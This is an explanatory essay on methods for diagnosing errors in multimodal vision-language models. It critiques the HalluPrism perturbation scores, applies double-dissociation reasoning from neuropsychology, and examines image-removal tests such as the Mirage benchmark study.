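# Behavioural probing and causal explanation of failures in multimodal models

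## What counts as explaining a multimodal model's error

A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, usually an image and a written question, and answers in text. To study its mistakes, researchers can alter the image or the question and record how the answer changes. They can also examine and change the numbers the network computes between input and output. The two methods give different evidence about where an error came from, and authors often describe one in words that fit only the other.

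A photograph shows a traffic cone to the right of a parked car. A user asks whether the cone is to the left of the car, and the model answers yes with high confidence. *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) uses this case to argue that a single confident mistake can have quite different causes. The network may never have encoded the cone's position, because the cone is small, blurred or half hidden. It may have encoded the position but not used it, answering instead from a language prior, the tendency to give whatever is plausible from the text alone. Or it may have registered both objects but related them wrongly, assigning the car's side to the cone.

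The user sees the same "yes" in each case. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) studies simpler models that only score how well a caption fits an image, and raises the same problem with benchmarks. A poor score on left and right cannot show whether the relation is absent from the model or present but inaccessible.

### How an image becomes a word

A vision encoder first cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The encoder is usually a transformer, which processes a patch in nearly the same way wherever the patch lies, so it has to attach a position code to each one. A projector then converts the encoder's vectors into visual tokens, in the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives these tokens in a row, together with the tokens of the question.

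The language model is a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, for example from the patches that show the cone to the word "cone" in the question. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The intermediate values are the model's activations. After the last layer, an output layer turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

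Information about left and right could enter this chain at several points, which Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested separately in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* They mirrored the encoder's position codes horizontally without moving any pixels. In three models from different series, this edit alone produced the same answer as actually flipping the image on 84.3 to 93.2 per cent of left–right questions. Mirroring the position numbers inside the language model changed at most 2.8 per cent of the answers that had been right on both the original and the flipped image, though the design of that test makes it weak in one of the series.

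The large figure includes flips caused by the disruption itself. With only two possible answers, any disturbance of the position codes will produce some flips, and shifting the codes by half the grid also flipped most answers. In a later check, random shuffles flipped 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points more answers when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they kept it, so the answers do depend on the objects' order in the position code. In most of the remaining errors, the models gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. Cui and colleagues take this as a hint that the models have trouble relating the objects, locating them, or using the reference object, but the pattern does not show which.

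### Confidence, and how to grade a score

Prakash and colleagues define confidence in an answer of N tokens as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, c = exp[(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ)], where each p(tᵢ) is conditioned on the image, the question and the earlier tokens. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. A high value means that the model assigned its tokens high probability, but it doesn't show whether the image or the question made them probable.

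Researchers commonly grade a score like this by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model has made five mistakes, two of them spatial. A score meant to pick out spatial errors gives those two 0.9 and 0.5, and gives the other three 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The spatial error has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one spatial and one other error (the exception is 0.5 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5.

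In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a model with and without its visual features and used the gap in each token's log-probability to predict which tokens were hallucinated. On 50 images, the gap reached an AUROC of 0.588, against 0.401 for confidence and 0.380 for entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. Zhao and colleagues report that the gap outperformed the other two, but an AUROC below 0.5 means that a score ranks cases backwards, and reversing the signs gives 0.599 for confidence and 0.620 for entropy. On these figures, both measures separated the tokens slightly better than the gap did, though in the opposite direction from the one expected. Researchers would have to confirm the reversed signs on new images before relying on them.

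### Two kinds of probe, and family versus source

"Probe" has two meanings in this literature. A behavioural probe is a controlled change to the input, such as blurring the photograph or swapping "left" for "right" in the question, made to see how the answer changes. A trained probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the activations, for instance to predict the cone's side from the vector at the word "cone". Success with a trained probe shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the classifier may have learned a correlated property instead, and that later layers may never use what it found. Because the term is ambiguous, Cui and colleagues, who call their position-code edit a probe, specify that they do not mean a classifier.

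A failure family is the visible type of an error, such as a wrong claim about an object, an attribute or a spatial relation. A failure source is whatever produced the error. Prakash and colleagues assign families largely by benchmark, so every mistake on VSR, a test of spatial relations, counts as a spatial or relation error. The cone mistake would get that label whether the encoder failed to represent the cone or the language model didn't use the encoder's representation of it.

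The two notions are easily confused. The title of the first proposition in *HalluPrism* refers to the "failure source", but the labels in the proof are failure families. The proof correctly shows that a rule based on confidence alone must sometimes err unless confidence already determines the label. It does not establish whether confidence could identify a source.

Errors of one family can also arise in different parts of the network. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) compares relation questions from VSR, which ask for a single spatial judgement, with relation steps in GQA, where the model has to chain several operations. The effects of disabling parts of the network differed between correct and incorrect answers. The feed-forward networks at the objects' positions stood out on VSR, while on GQA it was attention in the late layers, where the answer draws on information about the objects. A classifier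 that labelled all of these "relation error" would be correct but would not capture this difference.

### Six claims that need different evidence

When someone claims to know why the model got the cone wrong, the claim could be any of the following.

1. A score predicts the type of error. This takes a set of labelled mistakes and a good AUROC on cases that played no part in fitting the score. Perturbation-response scores, which summarise how the answer moves under altered inputs, often serve this purpose.
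2. The answer depends on a feature of the input. Someone has to change that feature, hold the rest as still as possible, and watch the answer change. Sharpening the cone would be such a test.
3. Supplying an intermediate answer changes the result. A researcher writes into the prompt that the cone is near the right edge and the car in the middle, and the model now answers correctly. The model can evidently work with that fact when it arrives as text. It may or may not have lacked the fact before.
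4. The activations encode the information. A trained probe has to recover the cone's side on new photographs, and do so better than a probe of the same power could manage on arbitrary labels.
5. The model uses that information. Here researchers must change the information inside the network and see the answer change with it. Activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with its counterpart from another, is the standard tool.
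6. The mechanism is known. This requires the components, what each one computes and how they produce the answer together, along with some reason to reject rival accounts that would fit the same experiments.

A study doesn't have to establish these claims in order. Sharpening the cone can correct the answer even if nobody has fitted a probe, and a probe can detect which side the cone is on even when the model's answer doesn't depend on that information. The last claim is the hardest to establish, because showing that a component matters in an experiment is still a local finding. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that inferring a mechanism from such findings requires its own inferential principles, and they propose five.

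Published claims about models are often worded more strongly than the evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims about the internal workings of models from 50 papers. They found that 53.5 per cent could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported, or 47 per cent under more lenient coding. Language models did most of the labelling and agreed with one another only moderately, so the result is no more precise than "about half".

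The word "encodes" can mislead because papers use it in two senses. In their coding, Joshi and colleagues treat it as a strong claim about the model's own computation and use "decodable" for what a trained probe establishes. Many other authors use "encoded" in a weaker sense, as in the list above, to mean that information is recoverable from the activations, whether or not the model uses it.

### Changing an input is a causal experiment

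Causal inference has a notation that distinguishes observing from intervening. In it, p(wrong | blurred) is the share of wrong answers among photographs in which the cone happens to be blurred. Those photographs may also be darker or taken from further away, and either could be the real cause of the errors. The share of wrong answers after a researcher has taken a set of photographs and blurred the cone in each is p(wrong | do(blurred)), where the do-operator marks that the researcher set the value. Darkness and distance stay as they were, so they cannot account for a change in the answers.

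This definition does not require the researcher to examine the network's internals. Joshi and colleagues put do(input = x′) and do(activation = a′) on the same level of causal evidence, one above correlation. The common contrast between "behavioural" and "causal" methods is therefore a poor one. Prakash and colleagues call their scores behavioural probes and rightly deny that they reveal causes inside the model. But if blurring the photograph changes the answer from "yes" to "no" in a model that decodes without randomness, the blur caused the change. Experiments on inputs show the causal effects of those inputs, whereas experiments on activations give evidence about the causal role of internal parts. Input experiments can also guide activation experiments. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the opposition between behavioural and mechanistic approaches "at best, misleading",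 partly because behavioural work finds and catalogues the phenomena that a mechanism has to explain.

The weak point of an input experiment is usually the description of what changed. Flipping a photograph simultaneously reverses the content of the patches, their assignment to position codes and the order in which they reach the language model, which is why Cui and colleagues edited the codes alone. Zhao and colleagues clearly intervene when they zero the visual features, although they write their comparison in do-notation and say they mean it only descriptively. It is unclear whether the resulting drop in a token's probability measures how much that token relied on the image in an ordinary run, because replacing the image features with zeros puts the model in an unusual state. Edits to activations have the same difficulty. Joshi and colleagues point out that the effect may depend on where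 the replacement came from and how strongly the researcher applied it.

### An average effect and the cause of one error

Most experiments report an average over many inputs. Suppose sharpening 100 photographs corrects 30 answers and spoils 20. Accuracy rises by 10 points, although the edit changed 50 answers. If it had corrected 25 and spoiled 25, accuracy would not have changed. In both cases, a reader can't tell from the average whether sharpening corrected the answer for the cone photograph, spoiled it, or had no effect.

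Explaining a model's error on a particular photograph requires asking what the model would have answered if one thing had been different. When a model samples its words at random, an intervention shows only how the probabilities shift. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) addresses this by sampling random noise consistent with the original text and reusing it in the altered model. Without randomness, the input and weights fix every activation, so rerunning the model with the change gives the answer directly.

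Joshi and colleagues take the stricter view that activation patching by itself cannot support counterfactual claims about a single run, because it lacks a model of what to hold fixed. That seems too strong for a deterministic network and a fully specified edit. But their objection does apply when the edit is meant to represent an idea. The condition "if the model had encoded the cone's position" does not specify a single setting of the activations, and different settings that fit the description may give different answers.

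*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) tries to diagnose errors from individual samples. It looks for the location code that the language model attaches to each object. If the code is wrong and the answer agrees with it, the later reasoning is probably not at fault. In that case, covering parts of the image helps determine whether the fault lies in the vision encoder or in the step that attaches the code. The paper qualifies each inference with "likely", and the procedure ultimately identifies a model's bottleneck.

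Even a clean rerun can mislead when an error has two causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) shows that experiments which change one thing at a time systematically miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect. Suppose the encoder lost the cone's position, and the wording of the question would have produced "yes" anyway. Restoring the position alone leaves the answer wrong, and so does neutralising the wording alone, so two separate tests would wrongly rule out both causes. A change can also correct the answer without reversing the cause of the error. A sharper photograph, a hint in the prompt and a patched activation may each turn the same "yes" into "no", but not all of them, and perhaps none, undo what went wrong in the original run.

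## Scores built from responses to altered inputs

Perturbation-response scores compare a model's answer to the original input with its answers to several altered ones, in the hope of telling apart mistakes that have the same wording and confidence. HalluPrism, which Prakash and colleagues released in August 2026, gives every answer three such scores. V measures sensitivity to a degraded image, L measures how much confidence remains when a blank image replaces the photograph, and A measures instability when the researchers ask for a description first or reverse the relation in the question.

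The scores roughly match the three suspected causes of the traffic-cone error: weak visual evidence, a language prior, and a wrongly assigned relation. Prakash and colleagues tested whether each score responds mainly to its own kind of disturbance and found that in most cases it does not.

The four models are Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and two versions of the open model LLaVA, one with Mistral as its language model and one with Vicuna. Each answered the same 14,610 questions, giving 58,440 outputs in total. Of these questions, 9,000 come from POPE, which asks whether an object is present; 4,319 from VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind and low-vision people; 951 from HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions; and 340 from VSR. Because POPE supplies 62 per cent of the questions, pooled results mostly reflect performance on yes-or-no questions about objects.

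Every model always outputs its most probable next token, so the answers involve no random sampling. Scoring one answer takes seven runs of the model, or eight on VSR.

### From altered inputs to three numbers

For V, Prakash and colleagues keep the question fixed and degrade the image in four ways. They blur it heavily, crop it to the middle half of its width and height, darken it to 30 per cent of its brightness, and add random noise. If F is the share of these four images that change the answer, and D is the average absolute change in confidence, then

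V = 0.6 × F + 0.4 × min(2D, 1).

If the model answers "yes" to the cone question, switches to "no" for the blurred image but not for the other three, and its confidence shifts by 0.10 on average, then V = 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.23. Changed answers usually make up most of the score. In a check on 10,540 outputs, 26.3 per cent of the degraded images changed the answer and V averaged 0.196, so changed answers contributed about four fifths of the average score.

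L divides the confidence on a blank image by the confidence on the original and caps the result at 1:

L = min(c_blank / c_clean, 1).

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.81, L is 0.90. The formula doesn't include the answer itself, so a model that answers "yes" at 0.90 with the photograph and "no" at 0.81 without it also gets 0.90. Prakash and colleagues therefore compute a stricter answer-persistence score, which equals L when the two answers match and zero when they differ.

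A comes from changes to the prompt. The grounding check asks the model to describe the image in one sentence and then answer the original question. It contributes P_g, which is 0.5 if the answer changes, plus the shift in confidence up to a limit of 0.5. On VSR there is also a relation swap, in which "left" becomes "right" or "above" becomes "below". Its term P_r is 1 if the model gives the same answer to the swapped statement and 0 if it gives a different one. Where a swap is available,

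A = 0.4 × P_g + 0.6 × P_r,

and everywhere else A is simply P_g. If the cone answer survives the grounding check with a shift of 0.10, and the model also says "yes" when asked whether the cone is to the right, then A = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.64. On POPE, where no swap exists, the same response to the grounding check would give 0.10. Prakash and colleagues accordingly warn against comparing raw values of A between datasets with and without swaps.

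The relation term misses the error it is meant to catch, a reversed relation, because it detects only a failure to change the answer. When the cone is on the right, a model that sees both objects but consistently reverses left and right says "yes" to "Is the cone to the left?" and "no" to "Is the cone to the right?". Both answers are wrong, but because they differ, P_r is zero and A falls to 0.04.

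P_r can also penalise a correct model. If a cone is directly in front of the car, the statements "the cone is to the left of the car" and "the cone is to the right of the car" are both false, but a model that answers "false" to both receives P_r = 1.

The averages on VSR suggest that these worries matter in practice. Qwen3-VL judged 87.4 per cent of the statements correctly and had a mean A of 0.613. LLaVA-Vicuna judged 51.5 per cent correctly, about what guessing would give, and had a mean A of only 0.105. If every statement had a usable swap, LLaVA-Vicuna kept its answer on at most 17.5 per cent of them (0.105 divided by 0.6). A model that went by the sentence and ignored the picture could change its answer that often and still be right about half the time. Alternatively, few statements may have had a usable swap. In either case, a low A does not show that a model judges relations well.

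V has a similar problem with weak visual evidence. Mean V rose with the strength of the degradation, from 0.132 with mild settings to 0.196 with standard ones and 0.252 with severe ones. But degrading a photograph that is already useless can hardly make it less informative. In VizWiz, questions that people could not answer from the photograph had a mean V of 0.124, against 0.289 for answerable ones. The form of the answers may explain part of this gap, since "unanswerable" is a single fixed reply, while a short free answer can change in many ways. Still, a low V can mean either that the visual evidence is good enough to withstand blurring or that it was already too poor for blurring to matter.

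### Why L is almost always the largest score

The average for L ranges from 0.914 to 1.000 across the sixteen combinations of model and dataset, whereas the highest average for V is 0.303. L is the largest of the three scores in 58,287 of the 58,440 outputs (99.7 per cent), A in 151 and V in 2.

The formulas make this result hard to avoid on questions with two possible answers, which make up about 70 per cent of the outputs. A model that puts nearly all its probability on "yes" and "no" must give its chosen answer a probability of about 0.5 or more, even when the image is blank, so L cannot fall much below 0.5. V can exceed an L of 0.9 only if all four degraded images change the answer and the average shift in confidence is above 0.375. If only three images change the answer, V is at most 0.85.

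When the answer-persistence version replaces the original L, L is the largest score in 51.6 per cent of outputs, A in 27.9 per cent and V in 20.4 per cent. L's share is almost exactly the share of outputs in which the model gives the same answer with and without the photograph, 51.7 per cent. When the answers match, the stricter L is nearly always close to 1 and higher than the other two scores. When they differ, it is zero and cannot be the largest. In practice, it records whether the answer stayed the same. In nearly half the outputs counted as "L-dominant" under the original formula, the model changed its answer on the blank image and was almost as confident in the new one.

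Prakash and colleagues conclude that how often each score is the highest has little diagnostic meaning, and they use all three scores when they train classifiers to predict the type of failure. To choose a correction for an individual answer, they take each score, subtract its average for that model and dataset, and divide by the standard deviation. They treat the score with the highest result as dominant.

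Rescaling prevents L from always being the dominant score, but it can let tiny differences decide the label. Suppose L averages 0.998 with a standard deviation of 0.002, while V averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.20. An answer with L = 1 and V = 0.23 is 1 standard deviation above average on L and 0.65 above on V, so it is labelled L-dominant even though its L is only 0.002 above average. The labels also depend somewhat on the choice of degradations. Leaving out any one of the four changed the dominant score for between 2.2 and 10.2 per cent of examples.

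### Does each score respond to its own manipulation?

If V, L and A measure separate things, damaging the image should mainly change V, damaging the question should mainly change L, and disrupting the link between image and question should mainly change A. Prakash and colleagues test this with "ruined inputs", which are more drastic than the alterations used to compute the scores.

Visual ruin degrades the image more strongly. Language ruin replaces the question with an unrelated one, such as "What is the capital city of France?", followed by an instruction on answer format. Alignment ruin inverts the relation or the polarity of the question. Where that is impossible, the researchers instruct the model to give the opposite of its normal answer. They then compute all three scores with the ruined input as the starting point and subtract the scores of the original.

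A check passes when the intended score has the largest absolute change. With three kinds of ruin in sixteen combinations of model and dataset, there are 48 checks, and 18 pass. Visual ruin passes in 11 of 16 settings, language ruin in 2 and alignment ruin in 5. (One sentence in the appendix gives 10 for visual ruin, but the listed outcomes contain 11.)

If the largest of the three changes fell on a random score, a third of the 48 checks, or 16, would pass on average. The actual total is 18, and chance alone would move the count by about 3 in either direction if the checks were independent. This benchmark is rough, though, because some scores can change more easily than others. On POPE, an answer that flips under the grounding check adds 0.5 to A, while one flip among the four degraded images adds 0.15 to V. L starts so near its ceiling that it can barely rise, and it changed the most in only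 four of the 32 checks with visual or language ruin. Prakash and colleagues rescale the scores before choosing corrections, but they compare raw changes in this test.

The check can also pass despite considerable spillover. When the researchers ruined the VSR images for LLaVA-Mistral, V fell by 0.153 and A by 0.093, yet the check passed. Averaging could conceal more spillover, because the reported outcomes depend on the average signed change in each setting, so rises and falls cancel out.

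The rule in the main text and the formal definition in the appendix can also give different results when a score falls. For Qwen3-VL on HallusionBench, visual ruin changed V, L and A by −0.09, +0.01 and −0.01. This passes the check under the main text's rule, because V changed the most in absolute value. But the main text refers to Definition A.1 for the condition, and that definition compares signed changes and requires the intended one to be the largest. The result then fails, because −0.09 is the smallest of the three. The missing absolute values are probably a slip, since the proof that follows describes the definition as "magnitude-based".

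The slip greatly changes the count. Visual ruin lowered V in all sixteen settings, and V never had the largest signed change. Across all 48 published results, the signed rule gives nine or ten passes, depending on one case whose values round to zero.

A third way to read the same results is to compare each score only with itself, checking whether V changes more under visual ruin than under language or alignment ruin, and likewise for the other scores. This removes the problem of unequal scales and produces a very different pattern.

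| Ruin and intended score | Intended score has the largest change in size | Intended score has the largest signed change | Score changes more than under either other ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, V | 11 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Language, L | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Alignment, A | 5 of 16 | 5 or 6 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

In the last column, V and L each have one more setting tied to three decimal places. In most settings, L responds more to language ruin than to anything else, but it fails the published test because A or V, which have wider scales, changed more.

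The fall in V under visual ruin makes sense because the ruined image is the new baseline, so V measures how much the answer changes when that image gets still worse. On VSR, the average V for Gemma 4 was 0.143 and fell by 0.143, to zero. This counts as a failure under a signed rule that requires a rise, though a sensitivity score arguably should fall when no visual evidence is left. It passes under a rule based on size, but so would a rise of 0.143. Predicting the direction before the experiment would have been a stricter test than either rule.

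Some of the movement between scores comes from the formulas and need not reflect anything inside the model. When visual ruin replaces one image with another of the same size, the blank-image run stays the same, because the blank canvas covers whatever was there. L can then change only through its denominator. Suppose confidence is 0.95 with the photograph and 0.57 with the blank canvas, which gives L = 0.60. If the ruined photograph lowers confidence to 0.60, L rises to 0.95, although the model's behaviour without the image has not changed. For LLaVA-Vicuna, visual ruin raised L by 0.074 on VSR and by 0.038 on HallusionBench, more than it moved V, and both checks failed. Under this arithmetic, the failures show that the ruined images lowered the model's confidence, but not that they changed its language prior.

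Language ruin has a different weakness, which is that it removes the question about cones and cars instead of strengthening or weakening the model's prior about them. If the prompt keeps the dataset's instruction on answer format, the model has to reply "yes" or "no" to a question about a capital city. Any answer is likely to be unstable, which may be why language ruin raised A by 0.293 for Qwen3-VL on POPE.

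Alignment ruin had almost no effect on the scores. None moved by more than 0.023 in any setting, and on POPE all three average changes round to zero for all four models. Its five passes involve changes in A of at most 0.003. An effective instruction to reverse every answer should change the scores, so the manipulation may have failed to alter most of the inputs, or the scores may be insensitive to it. Prakash and colleagues don't explain the zeros, and without an explanation the alignment checks provide very little evidence about whether A is selective.

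Prakash and colleagues conclude from the failed checks that the scores form a joint signature rather than three separate causal labels. That caution is justified, but the evidence is weaker for their claim that the mixed responses are "not a failure of the probe design". Scores that share components, manipulations that disturb several things and an alignment condition with almost no effect would produce the same pattern, whatever the model does internally.

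### What would 48 passes prove?

Even if better manipulations each changed one score and barely affected the other two, the model might not have three separate sources of error. Psychologists have debated this kind of inference for decades, using evidence from patients with brain injuries rather than from altered inputs.

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes two well-known patients. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat a string of digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had a severe head injury, learned new material normally but could recall only the first of two digits. Each patient shows a dissociation, in which one ability is impaired and another is spared. Together they form a double dissociation, a term the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. A single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder. When another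 patient fails the supposedly easier task and passes the harder one, a simple difference in difficulty cannot explain both results, and many researchers took such pairs as evidence of separate mental systems.

A full pass on the selectivity test would resemble a double dissociation, with manipulations in place of injuries and scores in place of tasks, so the same objections apply. In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued that a single process can mimic a double dissociation. They also objected that the inference assumes selective influence, meaning that each variable acts on only one process, and they thought most psychologists would reject this assumption. Replacing the question in HalluPrism violates it, because the change removes the prior that the old question invoked and also alters which parts of the image matter.

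Two tasks can be impaired separately even if they depend on almost the same machinery. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts and another with the opposite allergy. An observer who knew nothing of anatomy might infer two digestive systems. He adds that back-up strategies can have a similar effect. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the right hand and the legs. A person with an injured right hand can't write but can still pick fruit with the left, while a person with injured legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. A multimodal model has a similar back-up whenever it can guess the answer from the question, so removing the image may barely affect its accuracy on one type of question and greatly reduce it on another.

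Studies of artificial systems, whose parts researchers know, have confirmed this. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports on systematic damage to a simple electrical system, and argues that double dissociations typically will not reveal such a system's modules. Davies describes a neural network by David Plaut that reads words through their meaning. Removing 20 per cent of the connections in its forward pathway mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, and removing 70 per cent of those in a feedback pathway mainly impaired its reading of concrete ones. Yet the network has no module for either kind of word. Both pathways process both kinds, but they do different jobs, and the two kinds of word depend on those jobs to different degrees.

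Davies reports an argument by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice that comparing two tasks within each patient can produce a double dissociation even when both tasks rely on a single system with one pool of resources. If one task holds up under mild damage but collapses under severe damage, while the other declines steadily, a mildly injured patient will do better on the first task and a severely injured patient may do better on the second, even though the severely injured patient is worse than the other at both. Shallice's remedy is to compare the two patients on the same task, and to require that each patient does better than the other on one of the two tasks. The published test in HalluPrism compares different scores under the same manipulation, which is the weaker design. The last column of the table above is closer to Shallice's version, though it compares sizes of change rather than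 levels of performance.

Even Shallice's remedy assumes that more damage never improves performance. V violates the equivalent assumption if it is higher for mediocre photographs than for either excellent or useless ones. The invented scores below all depend only on how much visual evidence reaches the answer.

| Photograph | Visual evidence | V | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | High | 0.10 | 0.70 |
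| Blurred | Moderate | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Destroyed | None | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Blurring the clear photograph raises V by 0.30 and L by 0.15, so V changes more. Destroying it lowers V by 0.10 and raises L by 0.30, so L changes more. Both checks would therefore pass if a researcher had labelled blurring as the visual manipulation and destruction as the language manipulation, on the grounds that destruction leaves the model with only the text. They would also pass if the researcher compared each score's change under one manipulation with its change under the other. Yet the two manipulations only change a single underlying quantity by different amounts.

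Dunn and Kirsner proposed replacing double dissociation with a stricter pattern, the reversed association, in which two measures move in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) explain in *Beyond Existence* that if both measures depend on a single process p, and neither changes direction as p increases, then the two must either always move in the same direction or always move in opposite directions. Observing a reversed association therefore rules out a single process of this kind.

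HalluPrism reports a reversed association between V and L. For Qwen3-VL on HallusionBench, visual ruin lowered V by 0.09 and raised L by 0.01, while language ruin lowered V by 0.05 and L by 0.09. By Dunn and Kirsner's reasoning, more than one process must produce the two scores. But the invented photographs also show a reversed association, even though a single quantity produces both scores. V and L both rise from clear to blurred, and then V falls while L continues to rise. A single quantity can produce this pattern because V changes direction. The actual values for VizWiz and for ruined images give some reason to think that V also changes direction in practice, so it is unsafe to infer more than one process here. The rise of 0.01 in L is also small, and Prakash and colleagues report no margin of error for it.

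Kadlec and van Rooij add that even a valid reversed association wouldn't show that the processes are independent, contrary to Dunn and Kirsner's claim. In their counterexample, performance on one task is the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, but p₂ always equals −p₁². Performance is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and falls afterwards. Performance on a second task that rises steadily with p₁ will form a reversed association with the first, even though the two processes are not independent. Three scores that dissociated cleanly could therefore depend on parts of the model that are tightly linked.

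Davies defends double dissociation against the charge that it is worthless. He argues that, like most scientific evidence, it can support the theory that explains it best without proving that theory. KF's case mattered because the leading theory of the time held that memories reach long-term storage through short-term memory, which implied that nobody could have his pattern of impairment. A full pass on the selectivity test would likewise be evidence against a specific rival, such as the view that V, L and A all rise and fall with one general instability in the model's answers. It would not show which of the many accounts with more than one component is correct.

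The same reasoning limits what one can conclude from the 30 checks that failed. Davies notes that two abilities are often impaired together because a single injury damages two separate systems that lie next to each other in the brain. A decoy question or a heavily degraded image can likewise disturb separate parts of a model at once, so a manipulation that changes several scores doesn't show that their sources are entangled inside the model.

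## What removing the image shows about use of the image

A model can use a photograph and still give the answer it would have given without one. The L score in HalluPrism and several larger studies of benchmarks, however, rely on the idea that if the answer stays the same when the photograph is removed, the model never used it.

### Two models with the same responses

Suppose two models answer the question about the traffic cone. The first ignores the image and says "yes" because that is the more plausible answer from the text alone. The second finds both objects in the photograph but mixes up which side each is on, so it also says "yes". When the image is blank, the second model falls back on the same text-based prior as the first. Both models therefore say "yes" with 90 per cent confidence, whether they are given the photograph or the blank image.

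| Input | Model that never consults the image | Model that misreads the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph, cone on the right | Yes, 0.90 | Yes, 0.90 |
| Blank image | Yes, 0.90 | Yes, 0.90 |
| Mirrored photograph, cone on the left | Yes, 0.90 | No, 0.90 |

The first two rows are identical, so no score computed from them can distinguish the models. L is 1 for both models, even though only the second model's error came from the photograph.

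The mirrored photograph distinguishes the two models only because the second model's misreading varies with the image. If a fault made the second model place every cone on the left, the two models would agree on every photograph. A researcher would then have to change how the network represents the cone's position to tell the models apart.

De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, applied a mirror test to models that steer a simulated car. Mirroring the image of the road should swap the decisions "left" and "right", but the best of six models swapped them in only 13.4 per cent of testable cases. One of the six, Qwen3.5-9B, did so in 9.7 per cent, although it judged whether another vehicle was dangerously close with a balanced accuracy of 86.7 per cent. It evidently used the image to judge closeness but failed to use it properly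 to steer, so whether a given model uses a given image may depend on the task.

Correct answers can also stay the same when the image is removed. If the cone is on the left, a model may read its position accurately and also have a prior for "yes". Either would be enough to produce the correct answer, so removing the photograph doesn't change it. Mueller described this problem of two sufficient causes.

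On some questions, even a model with perfect vision would give the same answer without the image. When a POPE photograph contains no dog, the right answer to "Is there a dog?" is "no", as it is for a blank image.

A changed answer is better evidence, provided the model decodes without randomness. But it doesn't show which part of the photograph mattered, or whether the model was reacting to something odd about the substitute.

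*Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) tested a model on judging whether a sentence followed from a picture. The model scored at chance when the picture was all black, and only slightly better with the real one. The paper takes this small gap as a sign that the model makes limited use of visual information, but a model that used every picture and misread most of them would produce the same gap.

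### How much accuracy survives without images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that leading models often answer questions about images that nobody has sent. They asked the models 200 open-ended questions with no image attached. On average, the models answered more than 60 per cent of them without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues call this behaviour a mirage. For example, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate. When asked about a tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle.

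They then ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images. VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and general medicine, while MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME cover academic subjects and video. The "mirage score" is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. Average scores ranged from 70 to 80 per cent by model and from 60 to 99 per cent by benchmark.

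Guessing alone can produce a high ratio. If a test has four options per question and a model scores 40 per cent with images, random guesses without them would score 25 per cent, giving a ratio of 0.625. VQA-RAD has only yes-or-no questions in this study, so random guesses would score 50 per cent, and a model that scores 80 per cent with images would have the same ratio.

The published formula does not correct for chance. One way to do so is to subtract the chance rate g from both accuracies:

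corrected ratio = (accuracy without images − g) / (accuracy with images − g).

In the four-option example, this gives zero. Asadi and colleagues report enough raw counts to apply the correction to three models on three benchmarks. In the table, g is 25 per cent for MMMU-Pro, which they describe as having four options, and 20 per cent for the other two benchmarks, which have five.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
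|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
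| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

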